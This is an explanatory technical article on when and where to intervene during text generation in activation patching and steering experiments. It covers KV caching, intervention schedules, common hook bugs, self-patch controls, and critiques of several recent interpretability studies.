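# When and where to intervene during text generation in activation patching experiments

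## What must be decided when a patched model writes more than one token?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of its intermediate values (activations), copies them into a second run on a different input, and measures how the output changes. With language models, the measured output has usually been a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word. But these models normally write hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers now use patching in this setting too. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of instruction following, let the patched model write up to 4,096 tokens. In such experiments, the experimenter has to choose when to intervene as well as where, and the standard method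 doesn't specify when.

### How a language model generates text

If each word is one token, the prompt "The Colosseum is located in" fills positions 1 to 5 (a real tokenizer may well split "Colosseum"). A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds its results to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

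Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. Each attention head multiplies the residual stream at position $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at positions $j \le i$, converts the match scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds a transformed version of $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the residual stream at position $i$. So what the layers have computed about "Colosseum" at position 2 can reach position 5 ("in"), but no information can flow back from position 5 to position 2.

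After the last layer, the model converts the vector at position 5 into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The next token is either the one with the highest logit (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Suppose it is "Rome". Generation is autoregressive, which means that "Rome" joins the text as position 6 and the model predicts the following token from all six tokens.

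By the 1,000th token, in the example that Hugging Face's *Caching* gives, a prediction draws on 999 earlier tokens. Recomputing them each time would waste nearly all the work, since nothing at an earlier position can depend on a later one. The software therefore stores the keys and values of every position it has processed, at every layer, in a key-value (KV) cache, and later tokens read them from there. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefillShare*, write this as two operations of a model $F$ on a prompt $X$ of $n$ tokens:

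$$(y_1, C_n) = F(X, \varnothing), \qquad (y_t, \Delta C_t) = F(y_{t-1}, C_{n+t-2}).$$

The prefill, on the left, takes the whole prompt and an empty cache, and returns the first new token together with a cache that covers all $n$ positions. A decode step, on the right, takes only the latest token and the existing cache, and returns the next token plus one more position's worth of keys and values. For the running example this gives:

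| Forward pass | Processes | Cache afterwards covers | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | "The Colosseum is located in" (positions 1–5) | 1–5 | "Rome" |
| Decode step 1 | "Rome" (position 6) | 1–6 | "," |
| Decode step 2 | "," (position 7) | 1–7 | "Italy" |

Decode steps are easy to miscount by one. Generating three new tokens takes only two decode steps, because the prefill already produces "Rome", and "Italy" has no keys or values yet because no pass has processed it. An experimenter who intervenes only during the decode steps therefore does not affect the first word of the answer. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes building the cache without intervention from all but the last token of the prompt, then starting generation from that last token. The first pass with the intervention switched on then produces the first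 word.

After the prefill, the model can access the prompt only through the cache. For this reason, the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the probability of the output as conditional on the cache instead of the prompt. A patch at a prompt position can therefore affect output tokens after the first only through the cached keys and values or the tokens already generated.

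### Patching when the output is a single token

The usual experiment, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay it out, starts from two prompts that differ in one respect. Their pair contrasts the Colosseum with the Louvre, so here the partner prompt can be "The Louvre is located in". The procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
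2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt without interfering, to get a baseline.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again. When the computation reaches one chosen spot, say the residual stream after layer 10 at position 2, overwrite the vector there with the saved one from the Louvre run, and let the remaining layers compute from it.
4. Read off the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and compare it with the baseline.
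5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

This takes two prompts and three forward passes per patch, according to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts. If the logit difference moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information about which landmark the prompt names. The patch doesn't reveal information that the two prompts share. If the experimenter had patched from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same sweep would have located where the model stores the language of the prompt. Prompts of equal length help a great deal because position 2 in one run then corresponds to position 2 in the other, according to the documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work.

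Logits are a better measure than probabilities here because layers add to the residual stream, so their contributions to a logit difference roughly add up, whereas probabilities depend exponentially on the logits. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. However, a patch that damages the model tends to lower the logit of whichever answer the model favoured before, and the resulting change in logit difference can look like a shift towards the other answer. Checking the two logits separately helps distinguish such damage from a real shift.

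The direction of copying also affects what a patch tests. The prompt that elicits the behaviour under study is usually called "clean" and the other "corrupted". Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a component C activates only when both A and B do. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect on C because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run stops C from activating. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring A alone is enough to activate C, and corrupting A alone has no effect. So a patch with no effect does not show that the activation is irrelevant, however long the output is.

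"Clean" is ambiguous, though. In TransformerLens, the clean run supplies the activations and the run on the corrupted input receives them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also tested this direction. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), the patched run reads the clean prompt and receives corrupt activations. Elsewhere, a "clean generation" is the text the model writes without any intervention. The terms "source run", "patched run" and "unpatched run" are less ambiguous. The experimenter copies activations from the source run into the patched run, and the unpatched run is the patched run repeated without the intervention.

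The procedure above involves no choice of timing, because the patched run is a single forward pass and the experiment ends when the logits at position 5 appear. "Paris" is never fed back into the model, so a position, a layer and an activation type fully specify where to patch. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) defines a patch the same way, as a list of locations $(i, \ell)$ with a replacement vector for each. It considers only single-word predictions under greedy decoding, which makes the measurement precise.

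### Writing down an intervention schedule

The same notation stretches to longer outputs with one change. In *ReFT* (2024), a method that adapts a model by training small edits to its hidden states, an intervention consists of a function, a set of positions and a layer, with the positions drawn from the $n$ tokens of the input. If the model goes on to write $T$ tokens, it processes positions up to $n + T - 1$. An intervention schedule can then be any set of pairs

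$$S \subseteq \{1, \dots, n+T-1\} \times \{1, \dots, L\},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Whenever the patched run reaches a pair $(p, \ell)$ in $S$, the experimenter's code replaces the activation there. Positions up to $n$ belong to the prefill, and position $n + t$ belongs to decode step $t$, so naming a position also names a time. In the running example, with patches at a single layer $\ell$, the main schedules look like this:

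| Schedule | Pairs | Earliest output token it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only patching | $(1,\ell)$ to $(5,\ell)$, or some of these | "Rome", if position 5 is among them or a later layer can carry the change there |
| Single-step patching | $(6,\ell)$ | "," |
| Every-step patching, decode steps only | $(6,\ell)$, $(7,\ell)$ | "," |
| Every-step patching, prompt included | $(1,\ell)$ to $(7,\ell)$ | "Rome" |
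| Cache patching | Keys and values at $(1,\ell)$ to $(4,\ell)$ | "Rome", if the edit comes before the model processes position 5 |

Cache patching needs the extra label because it changes the stored keys and values that later positions read but leaves the residual stream at the edited position unchanged. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) vary the range of positions whose cache is replaced: the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer.

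### The choices behind the schedule

Experiments differ a lot in which positions they patch, even when they patch only the prompt. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches only the last prompt token. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) compares sets of positions inside a prompt that contains worked examples: all the example tokens, only their inputs, only their outputs, or only the last example. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use modes called "prompt_last", "prefill" and "all", where "all" continues through the decode steps. They record the mode with every run to avoid pooling results across modes. That seems like a good habit, because "we patched layer 20" could describe any of the three.

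The effect of a patch's timing depends on its layer. A patch to the output of layer $\ell$ changes the keys and values computed at that position only in later layers, so only those layers can carry its effect to later positions. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) works through the extreme case, an edit after the final layer. No attention follows, so an edit to the prompt can directly affect only the prediction made at the last prompt position, which is the first answer token. Later tokens can then change only because that token did. An early-layer patch and a late-layer patch to the same prompt position may therefore both turn "Rome" into "Paris" but leave very different keys and values for later tokens to attend to.

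How many steps to patch is partly an empirical question. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, repeatedly on the same prompts and kept those that produced both correct and false answers. Copying layer-20 activations from a correct run into a false one repaired the answer in 3 of 24 trials (12.5%) when the patch lasted one step and in 8 of 24 (33.3%) when it lasted four. Akarlar interprets this as a sign that correction takes sustained intervention. But a separate sweep in the same study, also patching layer 20 for one step, repaired 7 of 24 (29.2%). The longer patch may work better, but with so few trials and such different one-step results, the study doesn't establish that.

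Experimenters who patch generated positions must also decide which activations to copy. Prompts can be designed to have equal length, but two answers will rarely line up word for word, so position 7 of the source run may have no counterpart in the patched run. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by saving the outputs of selected attention heads at one token of the source run and substituting them for the same heads' outputs at every generation step. The drawback is that the substituted outputs stay the same while the content of the answer changes.

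The cache setting also affects whether a patch persists, so an experimenter can easily make this decision by accident. With caching on, a single patch during prefill changes the keys and values that later layers store, and every decode step reads the altered ones. If caching is off, the model recomputes the whole text for each new token, so the patch is gone by the second token unless the code applies it again. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* ran its patching code on every forward pass but changed activations only when the input was longer than one token. Without that check, the code would have copied the saved prompt activations onto each generated token. The check relies on caching, since without a cache every input is longer than one token. An experimenter can also restore the unpatched keys and values before the first decode step, so that the patch affects later tokens only through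 the choice of first token.

The last decision is what text the compared runs receive as input. Suppose the patch works, and the patched run writes "Paris, France" where the unpatched run writes "Rome, Italy". From position 6 onwards, the two runs have different words in their input. If their predictions differ after the comma, some of that difference may come from the patch and some from the word "Paris", which would have made "France" likely even without the patch. In free-running generation, each run continues from its own tokens, so the output shows the text that the intervention leads to, but the two causes are mixed together. In forced decoding, or teacher forcing, the experimenter feeds both runs the same fixed text and measures the model's next-token probabilities along it. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does this to score whole numbers rather than only their first token.

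## What can a patch applied only to the prompt show?

Prompt-only patching is the method most similar to the single-token experiment. The experimenter patches one forward pass, the prefill, and then lets the model write its whole answer. If the answer changes as expected, something the model computed while reading the prompt was enough to change it. The patch can make the model more or less likely to write an intermediate reasoning step, but it cannot directly supply that step or anything else the model works out while writing.

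### The procedure

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether activations from the Louvre prompt can turn a paragraph about Rome into one about Paris.

1. Run "The Louvre is located in" through the model once, without generating anything, and save the output of one component (say, the attention output of layer 10) at all five positions.
2. Match each position in the Louvre prompt to a position in the Colosseum prompt. Here the match is one to one.
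3. Attach a hook to the same component. A hook is a function that the software calls whenever that part of the model runs. It receives the activations and can return replacements.
4. Start generating from the Colosseum prompt. During the prefill, the hook receives five vectors and replaces them with the saved ones.
5. Remove the hook, or make it inactive, before the first decode step.
6. Let the model finish, and score the text, for example by checking whether it describes Paris.
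7. Generate from the Colosseum prompt again without the patch, using the same code and settings, and score that text too.

Step 7 is still needed when an unpatched answer already exists from an earlier evaluation. The earlier run may have used other settings or hardware, so the two texts could differ for reasons other than the patch.

How much a patch replaces also affects what its success shows. Replacing the whole residual stream at every prompt position is close to swapping the prompt. If the experimenter does this after layer 2, all later layers compute their keys and values from the Louvre prompt, and only the first two layers' cache entries still come from the Colosseum prompt. The model will probably write about Paris, but that reveals little about where it stores the landmark. After the last layer, the same replacement can directly change only the first word of the answer. A real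 effect should therefore usually depend on depth, and a result that looks the same at every layer is a reason to check the code.

### Three implementation errors

A hook that stays on after the prefill also runs at every decode step. With a cache, it then receives only the newest token's vector. The effect depends on how the code selects positions. Code that writes to "the last position" patches "in" during the prefill, then "Rome", the comma and every later token, so the experimenter runs every-step patching by accident. Code that copies as many saved vectors as will fit puts the activation of "The" onto every generated token. Code that indexes position 2 crashes, which is probably the best of these outcomes because the experimenter notices the error.

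An experimenter can limit a patch to the prompt by making the hook skip one-token inputs, as *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* did. Another way is to run the prefill separately with the hook on, take the first token from its logits, remove the hook, and continue from the resulting cache. This is possible because a cache object can be created beforehand and passed to the model, as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes.

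The second error is the reverse: with caching off, a patch applied only once disappears after the first token. The output may not reveal the problem, because a first word of "Paris" can keep the text on Paris by itself. To avoid this, the hook has to patch the same prompt positions in every pass. The same code can therefore be right under one cache setting and wrong under the other:

| When and where the hook acts | With a cache | Without a cache |
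|---|---|---|
| First pass only, at prompt positions | Prompt-only patching, as intended | Changes the first token, then disappears |
| Every pass, at numbered prompt positions | Crashes or patches generated tokens | Prompt-only patching, as intended |
| Every pass, at the last position | Every-step patching | Patches the newest position each time, but loses the earlier patches |

The third error is misalignment. Suppose the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in", which is one word longer than the Colosseum prompt. Copying by position number puts the activations of "Tower" onto "is", "is" onto "located", and "located" onto "in". The activations of the source prompt's final word aren't copied at all. If the patched model then writes nonsense, or still writes about Rome, the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the patched component doesn't carry information about the landmark.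 Prompts of equal length avoid this. When they aren't available, the experimenter can patch only the words that have a counterpart, or count positions from the end if the prompts share an ending.

Software can also shift token positions when the wording is identical. Many tokenizers put a special start token before the text. In TransformerLens, the generation function ignores the setting that controls this token and issues a warning. An experimenter who turned the token off while recording the source run could therefore patch one position away from the intended one. The fix recommended in the warning is to tokenize the prompt first and pass the tokens to the function. The library also pads shorter prompts on the left when it generates from several at once, so "Colosseum" may no longer be at position 2.

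### The self-patch as a check

A self-patch catches some of these errors with little extra work. The experimenter records the activations of the Colosseum prompt and patches them back into a run on the same prompt. Under greedy decoding, the text should match the unpatched text from step 7 token for token. The text will usually change if the hook stays on during decoding and overwrites the activations of generated tokens with those of the prompt, or if padding or a start token has shifted the positions between recording and generation. Rounding can also cause a mismatch when two tokens have almost the same logit, so it helps to compare the first-token logits as well, where a large difference points to a bug.

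A self-patch can't detect a patch that vanishes or a hook that never runs, because replacing activations with themselves changes nothing even when the patch works. To rule out these errors, the experimenter needs a patch that is certain to have an effect. Replacing the whole residual stream at an early layer is a good candidate, since it should produce something close to the source prompt's own continuation, with or without a cache. Misalignment between two different prompts needs a separate check, and printing the matched pairs of tokens is usually enough. A placebo patch, which copies unrelated content of matched size, tests whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer.

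### How libraries apply hooks during generation

The standard patching tools in TransformerLens don't generate text. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, `run_with_hooks` attaches hooks for one forward pass and then removes them. That suits single-token experiments. For longer outputs, an experimenter can call the generation function inside a `model.hooks(...)` block, which keeps the hooks active until the block ends. TransformerLens' source code calls the hooked model once per new token, with the cache on by default. A hook inside the block therefore runs at every step and needs a condition that determines when it applies the patch.

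Hooks that an experimenter adds by hand, outside such a block, are riskier because they stay attached until the experimenter removes them. A later baseline run that is meant to be unpatched may therefore still contain the patch. Running the baseline both before and after the patched run would expose this. TransformerLens can also return activations together with the generated text, but it computes them in an extra forward pass over the finished text, so they are not the activations that the patched model computed during generation.

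nnsight, another library for intervening on models, has a generation mode in which the experimenter can loop over the steps explicitly. With caching on, limiting the intervention to the first step gives prompt-only patching. The timing is then visible in the code, which makes the first error harder to commit by accident.

pyvene, a third library, also tracks time. Wu (2024), in *Introduction to pyvene*, explains that ordinary PyTorch hooks have no notion of it, and that pyvene's hooks keep a state so that an intervention can follow the effect through generation. One example adds a scaled embedding of a "happy" token to the MLP output of every layer while a small model writes a story. (The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.) A second example takes the added activations from a source prompt, " Happy", and specifies position 0. Wu doesn't state at which decoding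 steps this second addition applies, so anyone adapting it for prompt-only patching should count the hook's calls and log the positions it changes.

### Does thinking mode leave a trace in the prompt?

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* used prompt-only patching to study a difference that appears only in long outputs. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as "no commas". The Qwen3 models in the study can write a reasoning trace before the answer (thinking on) or answer directly (thinking off). Switching modes changed whether the model passed on 10 to 20% of prompts.

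The study grouped the constraint types by how thinking affected them. Five "Planning" types, such as reaching a word count or limiting the use of a letter, improved by 5.3 percentage points on average. Nine "Precision" types, such as writing in lowercase or ending with an exact phrase, fell by 8.5 points. Longer answers accounted for much of that fall, which was about 2 points among pairs of answers with similar lengths. The groups were chosen after the Qwen3 results were known, but the same split appeared in four models from another family, Hunyuan.

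The patching experiment tested whether these flips were already present in the prompt's activations, before the model wrote anything. For each flipped constraint, it copied activations from the prefill of the mode that passed into the prefill of the mode that failed. Each patch replaced one component in one layer, at every position up to the length of the shorter prompt. The model then wrote a new response by greedy decoding, and the patch counted as a success if that response satisfied the flipped constraint.

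The mean success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | Layers | Planning, attention | Planning, MLP | Precision, attention | Precision, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 58.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 43.5 | 43.4 |

With the four sizes pooled, at least one attention or MLP patch restored 81 of 156 Precision flips (51.9%) and 18 of 59 Planning flips (30.5%). From this gap, the study tentatively suggests that the information behind Precision constraints can more often be recovered from the prompt, and that some of the benefit for Planning depends on computation in the reasoning trace.

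One of several problems with that inference is that the study patched the two classes in opposite directions. For Planning, it copied thinking-on activations into failing runs with thinking off, and for Precision, it copied thinking-off activations into failing runs with thinking on. As a result, only the patched Precision runs wrote a reasoning trace before answering. The study acknowledges that this comparison isn't symmetric. Thinking also caused 39 Planning failures across the five model sizes the study evaluated, and patching these in the same direction as Precision would have allowed a closer comparison.

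The number of attempts matters less than one might expect, even though each flip received between 56 and 80 attention and MLP patches, depending on the model, and so had many chances to be restored by luck. The average patch still restored about 41% of Precision flips and 23% of Planning flips, only 11 and 7 points below the shares restored by at least one patch. The gaps are small because the successes were concentrated in particular flips. When any patch restored a flip, on average 77 to 78% of the patches tried on it did.

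That concentration is odd, though, because it means the choice of layer and component made little difference. Even replacing the whole residual stream, which is far more than one attention output, gave mean rates within one point of those in the table. The study takes this pattern as a sign that the recoverable information is spread throughout the network.

The prompts suggest a simpler explanation. Both versions, printed in an appendix to the study, are identical up to the start of the assistant's turn. The thinking-on prompt ends there, while the thinking-off prompt adds an empty thinking block. The whole thinking-on prompt is therefore the beginning of the thinking-off prompt, and the patch covers only this shared part. Since later tokens can't affect earlier positions, the activations there should be the same in both modes, apart from rounding. If the experiments used the prompts as printed,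 every patch was in effect a self-patch, replacing activations with practically identical ones, and should have restored nothing.

The most likely reason so many constraints passed is that many of the flips were unstable. The study selected constraints that had failed in one particular run, and some of those would pass if the model ran again. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but repeating the evaluation with other random seeds changed the difference between thinking on and off by up to 0.55 percentage points. That is a net change of about three prompts, and more could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out. The study ran its patching in bfloat16, a low-precision number format, in which a small rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the texts differ from then on. Any difference in settings between the original evaluation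 and the patching runs could have the same effect.

Unstable flips would account for the similar rates across components and for the concentration of successes. They might also account for the gap between the classes, because the patched Precision runs generated a reasoning trace before the answer, which gave a small early difference more text in which to grow. This explanation of the gap is speculative, since the study reports no unpatched reruns, self-patches or placebo patches that would test it. An unpatched rerun would have added only one generation per flip to the 84 to 120 that the study already ran.

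The existing data may allow a partial check of whether the patches caused the restored flips. In the Planning runs, the patched positions stop before the empty thinking block, so they don't include the last token of the prompt. Changing the last layer's attention or MLP output at those positions can't affect any generated token, because no later layer reads it. If last-layer patches restored Planning flips about as often as patches to other layers did, the patches were not the cause.

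Even if the patches had carried real differences, a failure to restore Planning would not have shown that the information was in the trace, since restoring one component can fail when the model needs several. An experiment on the trace itself would be more direct. Prompt-only patching also suits this switch poorly, because the two modes differ only in tokens that the thinking-on prompt lacks, so it has no activations to copy onto them. The method needs prompts that differ at a position they both have, as the Colosseum and Louvre prompts do.

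## What happens when the intervention is repeated at every generated token?

Some computation, such as a step in a calculation, happens only while the model generates its answer, so an experimenter has to patch during generation to affect it. Every patched token then needs a replacement activation, and the source run often has no suitable one. Suppose the patched run continues the Colosseum prompt with "Rome, Italy, and it", while the source run continued the Louvre prompt with "Paris, on the right bank". Copying by position number puts the activations of "right" onto "and" at position 10.

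### Where the replacement activations come from

Some interventions don't need a matching activation from another run for each generated token. Activation steering adds the same vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at every chosen position, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is often the difference between the model's mean activations on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that don't. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) used a baseline that added a vector from the last token of contrasting prompts to each new token during decoding, though its own method edits the cache once. Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a unit vector $r$, $h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot r)\,r$, and leaves activations with no such part unchanged.

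Overwriting the activation at every token with one saved activation also needs no counterpart, but it deletes what the model has computed about the current token. If the code replaces the whole residual stream after the last layer with the same vector at each step, the logits are identical every time, and greedy decoding repeats one token, such as "Paris", until it reaches the length limit. Replacing the outputs of a few attention heads, as *Goal Encoding in LLMs* did, removes less information because the rest of the residual stream still reflects the current token.

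Another solution is to run the source in lockstep with the patched run, giving both runs each token that the patched run generates. The source run then processes "The Louvre is located in Rome, Italy", so "Italy" is at position 8 in both. This requires one extra forward pass per token.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used this kind of pairing to study how prompts change activations. They had a model answer under a prompt that asked for some trait, then ran the same answer $y$ after the plain prompt and subtracted the activations token by token:

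$$\Delta_i = A_i(\text{trait prompt}, y) - A_i(\text{plain prompt}, y).$$

On Llama-3.2-3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed the activations a lot at some answer tokens and hardly at all at others. Adding a constant vector shifts the activations at every token equally, so it imitates the prompt poorly. Copying activations from the prompted run token by token preserves the variation.

In lockstep copying, $\Delta_i$ contains everything that has accumulated up to a given layer, so adding it at both layer 10 and layer 11 would count part of the effect twice. For edits at several layers, Heyman and Vandeputte define a second difference that isolates each layer's contribution. The source run also processes text it would not have generated, such as the false sentence "The Louvre is located in Rome", and the copied activations may partly reflect that falsehood. Copying the whole residual stream at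 every position, including the prompt, reproduces the source run's predictions. If the experimenter copies it only at generated positions, the later layers still read the Colosseum prompt from the cache.

Akarlar instead matched two recorded generations from the same prompt by step number. Until the two texts differ, such a patch is a self-patch and changes nothing, apart from rounding. At the first differing token, the contexts still match, but after it, the same step usually holds different words in different contexts. A patch at that first differing token carries the identity of the other run's word, along with anything else the model has computed. If it repairs a false answer, it may do so by supplying the right word. Akarlar included control patches from a correct run on a different prompt and from another false run on the same prompt. These help rule out that any disturbance would repair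 the answer, but neither supplies the right word without the rest of the computation.

Experimenters can also match tokens by their role in the text. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steers the tense and aspect of verbs, compares positions such as the last prompt token, the generated token before the verb and the first token of the generated verb. A patching experiment could pair the first verb of one text with the first verb of the other. This gives fewer patches, but each patched token has a meaningful counterpart. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* copies activations from any position of a reasoning run into the last prompt position of a direct-answer run, without matching tokens one to one. This is useful for finding source states that help, but it doesn't produce the sequence of replacements needed to patch every step.

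### How repeated doses accumulate

Suppose the code adds a vector to the output of layer 10 at every decode step while the model generates "Rome, Italy". At "Rome", layers 11 and above compute their keys and values from the edited activation. At the comma, the code adds the vector again, and when the later layers attend to "Rome", they also read the altered keys and values there. "Italy" is affected by the edits at both earlier tokens as well as its own, and each later token is affected by one more edit.

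This accumulation occurs only above the edited layer. If the words stay the same, the earlier edit does not change the layer-10 activation at the comma. When the experimenter edits several layers, the higher ones receive activations that earlier edits have changed.

A result by Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, gives a sense of the size of the inherited effect. They compare adding $\lambda r$ at a set of positions $P$ with adding $\beta r$ at only one of them, $j$. If $a_i$ is the attention that a later token pays to position $i$, the two edits have approximately the same effect on an attention head's output when

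$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in P} a_i}{a_j}.$$

This is because an edit of $\lambda r$ at position $i$ changes the value there by $\lambda W_V r$, where $W_V$ is the head's value matrix, and the head multiplies that change by $a_i$. The match is exact if the edit doesn't change the attention weights. The more the edit changes the query-key scores, the larger the error can be. Zhu and Zhu compared an edit of strength 0.1 at 128 positions with single edits of various strengths in OLMo 3 7B. The single edit with the strength predicted by the formula had the smallest average error.

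The inherited dose therefore depends on how much of a token's attention goes to edited positions. If attention were spread evenly, edited tokens would receive 17% of it at decode step 1 and 80% at step 20 after a five-token prompt, but only 2% at step 20 after a 1,000-token prompt. Real attention heads don't spread attention evenly, but a schedule that looks harmless in a short test may still behave differently with another prompt or answer length.

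Repeated edits can also build on each other through the words the model writes. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) uses this effect to set the steering strength. At each step, it compares the next-token probabilities of a steered and an unsteered model given the same text so far. When the text already has the desired property, the two predictions are close and the method adds almost no steering.

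Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, describe the carry-over between tokens with a simple linear model. Let $s_t$ be how well the activation at step $t$ aligns with the desired direction before any edit, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the code steers that token and 0 otherwise. Then

$$s_{t+1} = \phi s_t + (1-\phi)s_0 + g\,m_t + \text{noise},$$

where $s_0$ is the usual alignment without steering, $g$ is the effect of one dose on the next token, and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the alignment that persists. One dose raises the next token's alignment by $g$, the one after by $\phi g$, then $\phi^2 g$. Steering every token raises the average towards $s_0 + g/(1-\phi)$, so with $\phi = 0.8$ the eventual rise is five times the effect of one dose. The total levels off because old doses fade. Since this method measures alignment at the layer it steers, before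 adding the vector, $g$ can come only from changed words.

In this model, average alignment over a long text depends on how many tokens the code steers and hardly at all on which ones. However, Eshraghi and colleagues compared selection rules that could each steer the same fraction of tokens, and found that the choice of tokens did matter. One rule steers the least aligned tokens, and another also considers whether recent tokens have stayed below a target. These two changed behaviour more than the other rules and preserved fluency best, with the largest advantage when few tokens could be steered. So the selection must matter in ways that average alignment doesn't capture.

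Repeating an intervention at every token can have unwanted effects even when the output text is held fixed. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) gave a vision-language model a fixed answer and measured how steering changed the probability of each token. Steering with constant strength at every step disturbed the probabilities of many tokens that had little to do with the image. A second schedule used annotations to steer more strongly at object words and hallucinated words, which concentrated the effect on those words.

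### Four prompt tokens against the full sequence

The largest reported gap between a brief and a repeated intervention comes from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026). They trained vectors that make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. One kind acts on the first two and last two prompt tokens, and the other acts on every prompt token and every generated token. They measured how well the steered models still solved school mathematics problems from tinyGSM8K.

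The results below are for vectors trained with a standard language-modelling objective. AxBench is a benchmark that gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

| Measure | Vector | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tinyGSM8K accuracy (%) | None | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
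| | Four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| | Full sequence | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| | Full sequence, half strength | 33.6 | 75.2 | 82.0 |
| AxBench overall score | Four prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| | Full sequence | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Overall score on long prompts | Four prompt tokens | 0.362 | 0.489 | 1.036 |
| | Full sequence | 0.657 | 0.640 | 0.749 |

With a second training objective, the prompt-only vectors again came out ahead on AxBench, scoring 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102 against 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982.

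Much of the drop from 97.0% to 6.6% depends on the strength of the intervention. With the full-sequence vector at half strength, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy was 82.0%, higher than with the prompt-only vector. But the weaker vector steered less reliably. When the prompt told the model to avoid the concept, its overall score was 0.149, compared with 0.914 at full strength and 0.707 for the prompt-only vector. Prompt-only steering therefore offered a better compromise between accuracy and steering in these tests, although the accuracy figures at full strength exaggerate its advantage.

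Some of the lost accuracy may not reflect lost ability. Models steered with code-related concepts sometimes wrote a program that would have computed the right answer but didn't state the number. Bao and colleagues counted these answers as wrong.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the generated tokens. The mathematics prompts average about 1,000 tokens, and the full-sequence vector changes all of them, while the prompt-only vector changes four. A separate experiment with ten concepts per model shows how much the choice of prompt positions can matter. Each cell gives the best overall score, then the best score for including the concept:

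| Edited positions | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Every prompt token | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |

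Editing every prompt token and no generated ones introduced the concept most strongly, but gave lower overall scores than editing the full sequence. Editing the whole prompt can evidently be enough to hurt the answer. Gemma2-2B's attention patterns also suggest this. In a test with one concept and one instruction, about baking a cake, the full-sequence vector made several heads almost stop attending to the instruction and attend mostly to the start token. The collapse in mathematics could therefore come from the edits to the prompt, the repeated edits during the answer, or both. Testing vectors on generated tokens alone would have helped separate these causes.

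Bao and colleagues trained a separate vector for each schedule, and the two kinds point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.25. The results compare the best vector found for each schedule, which is useful for steering a model, but they don't show what happens when the same edit lasts longer.

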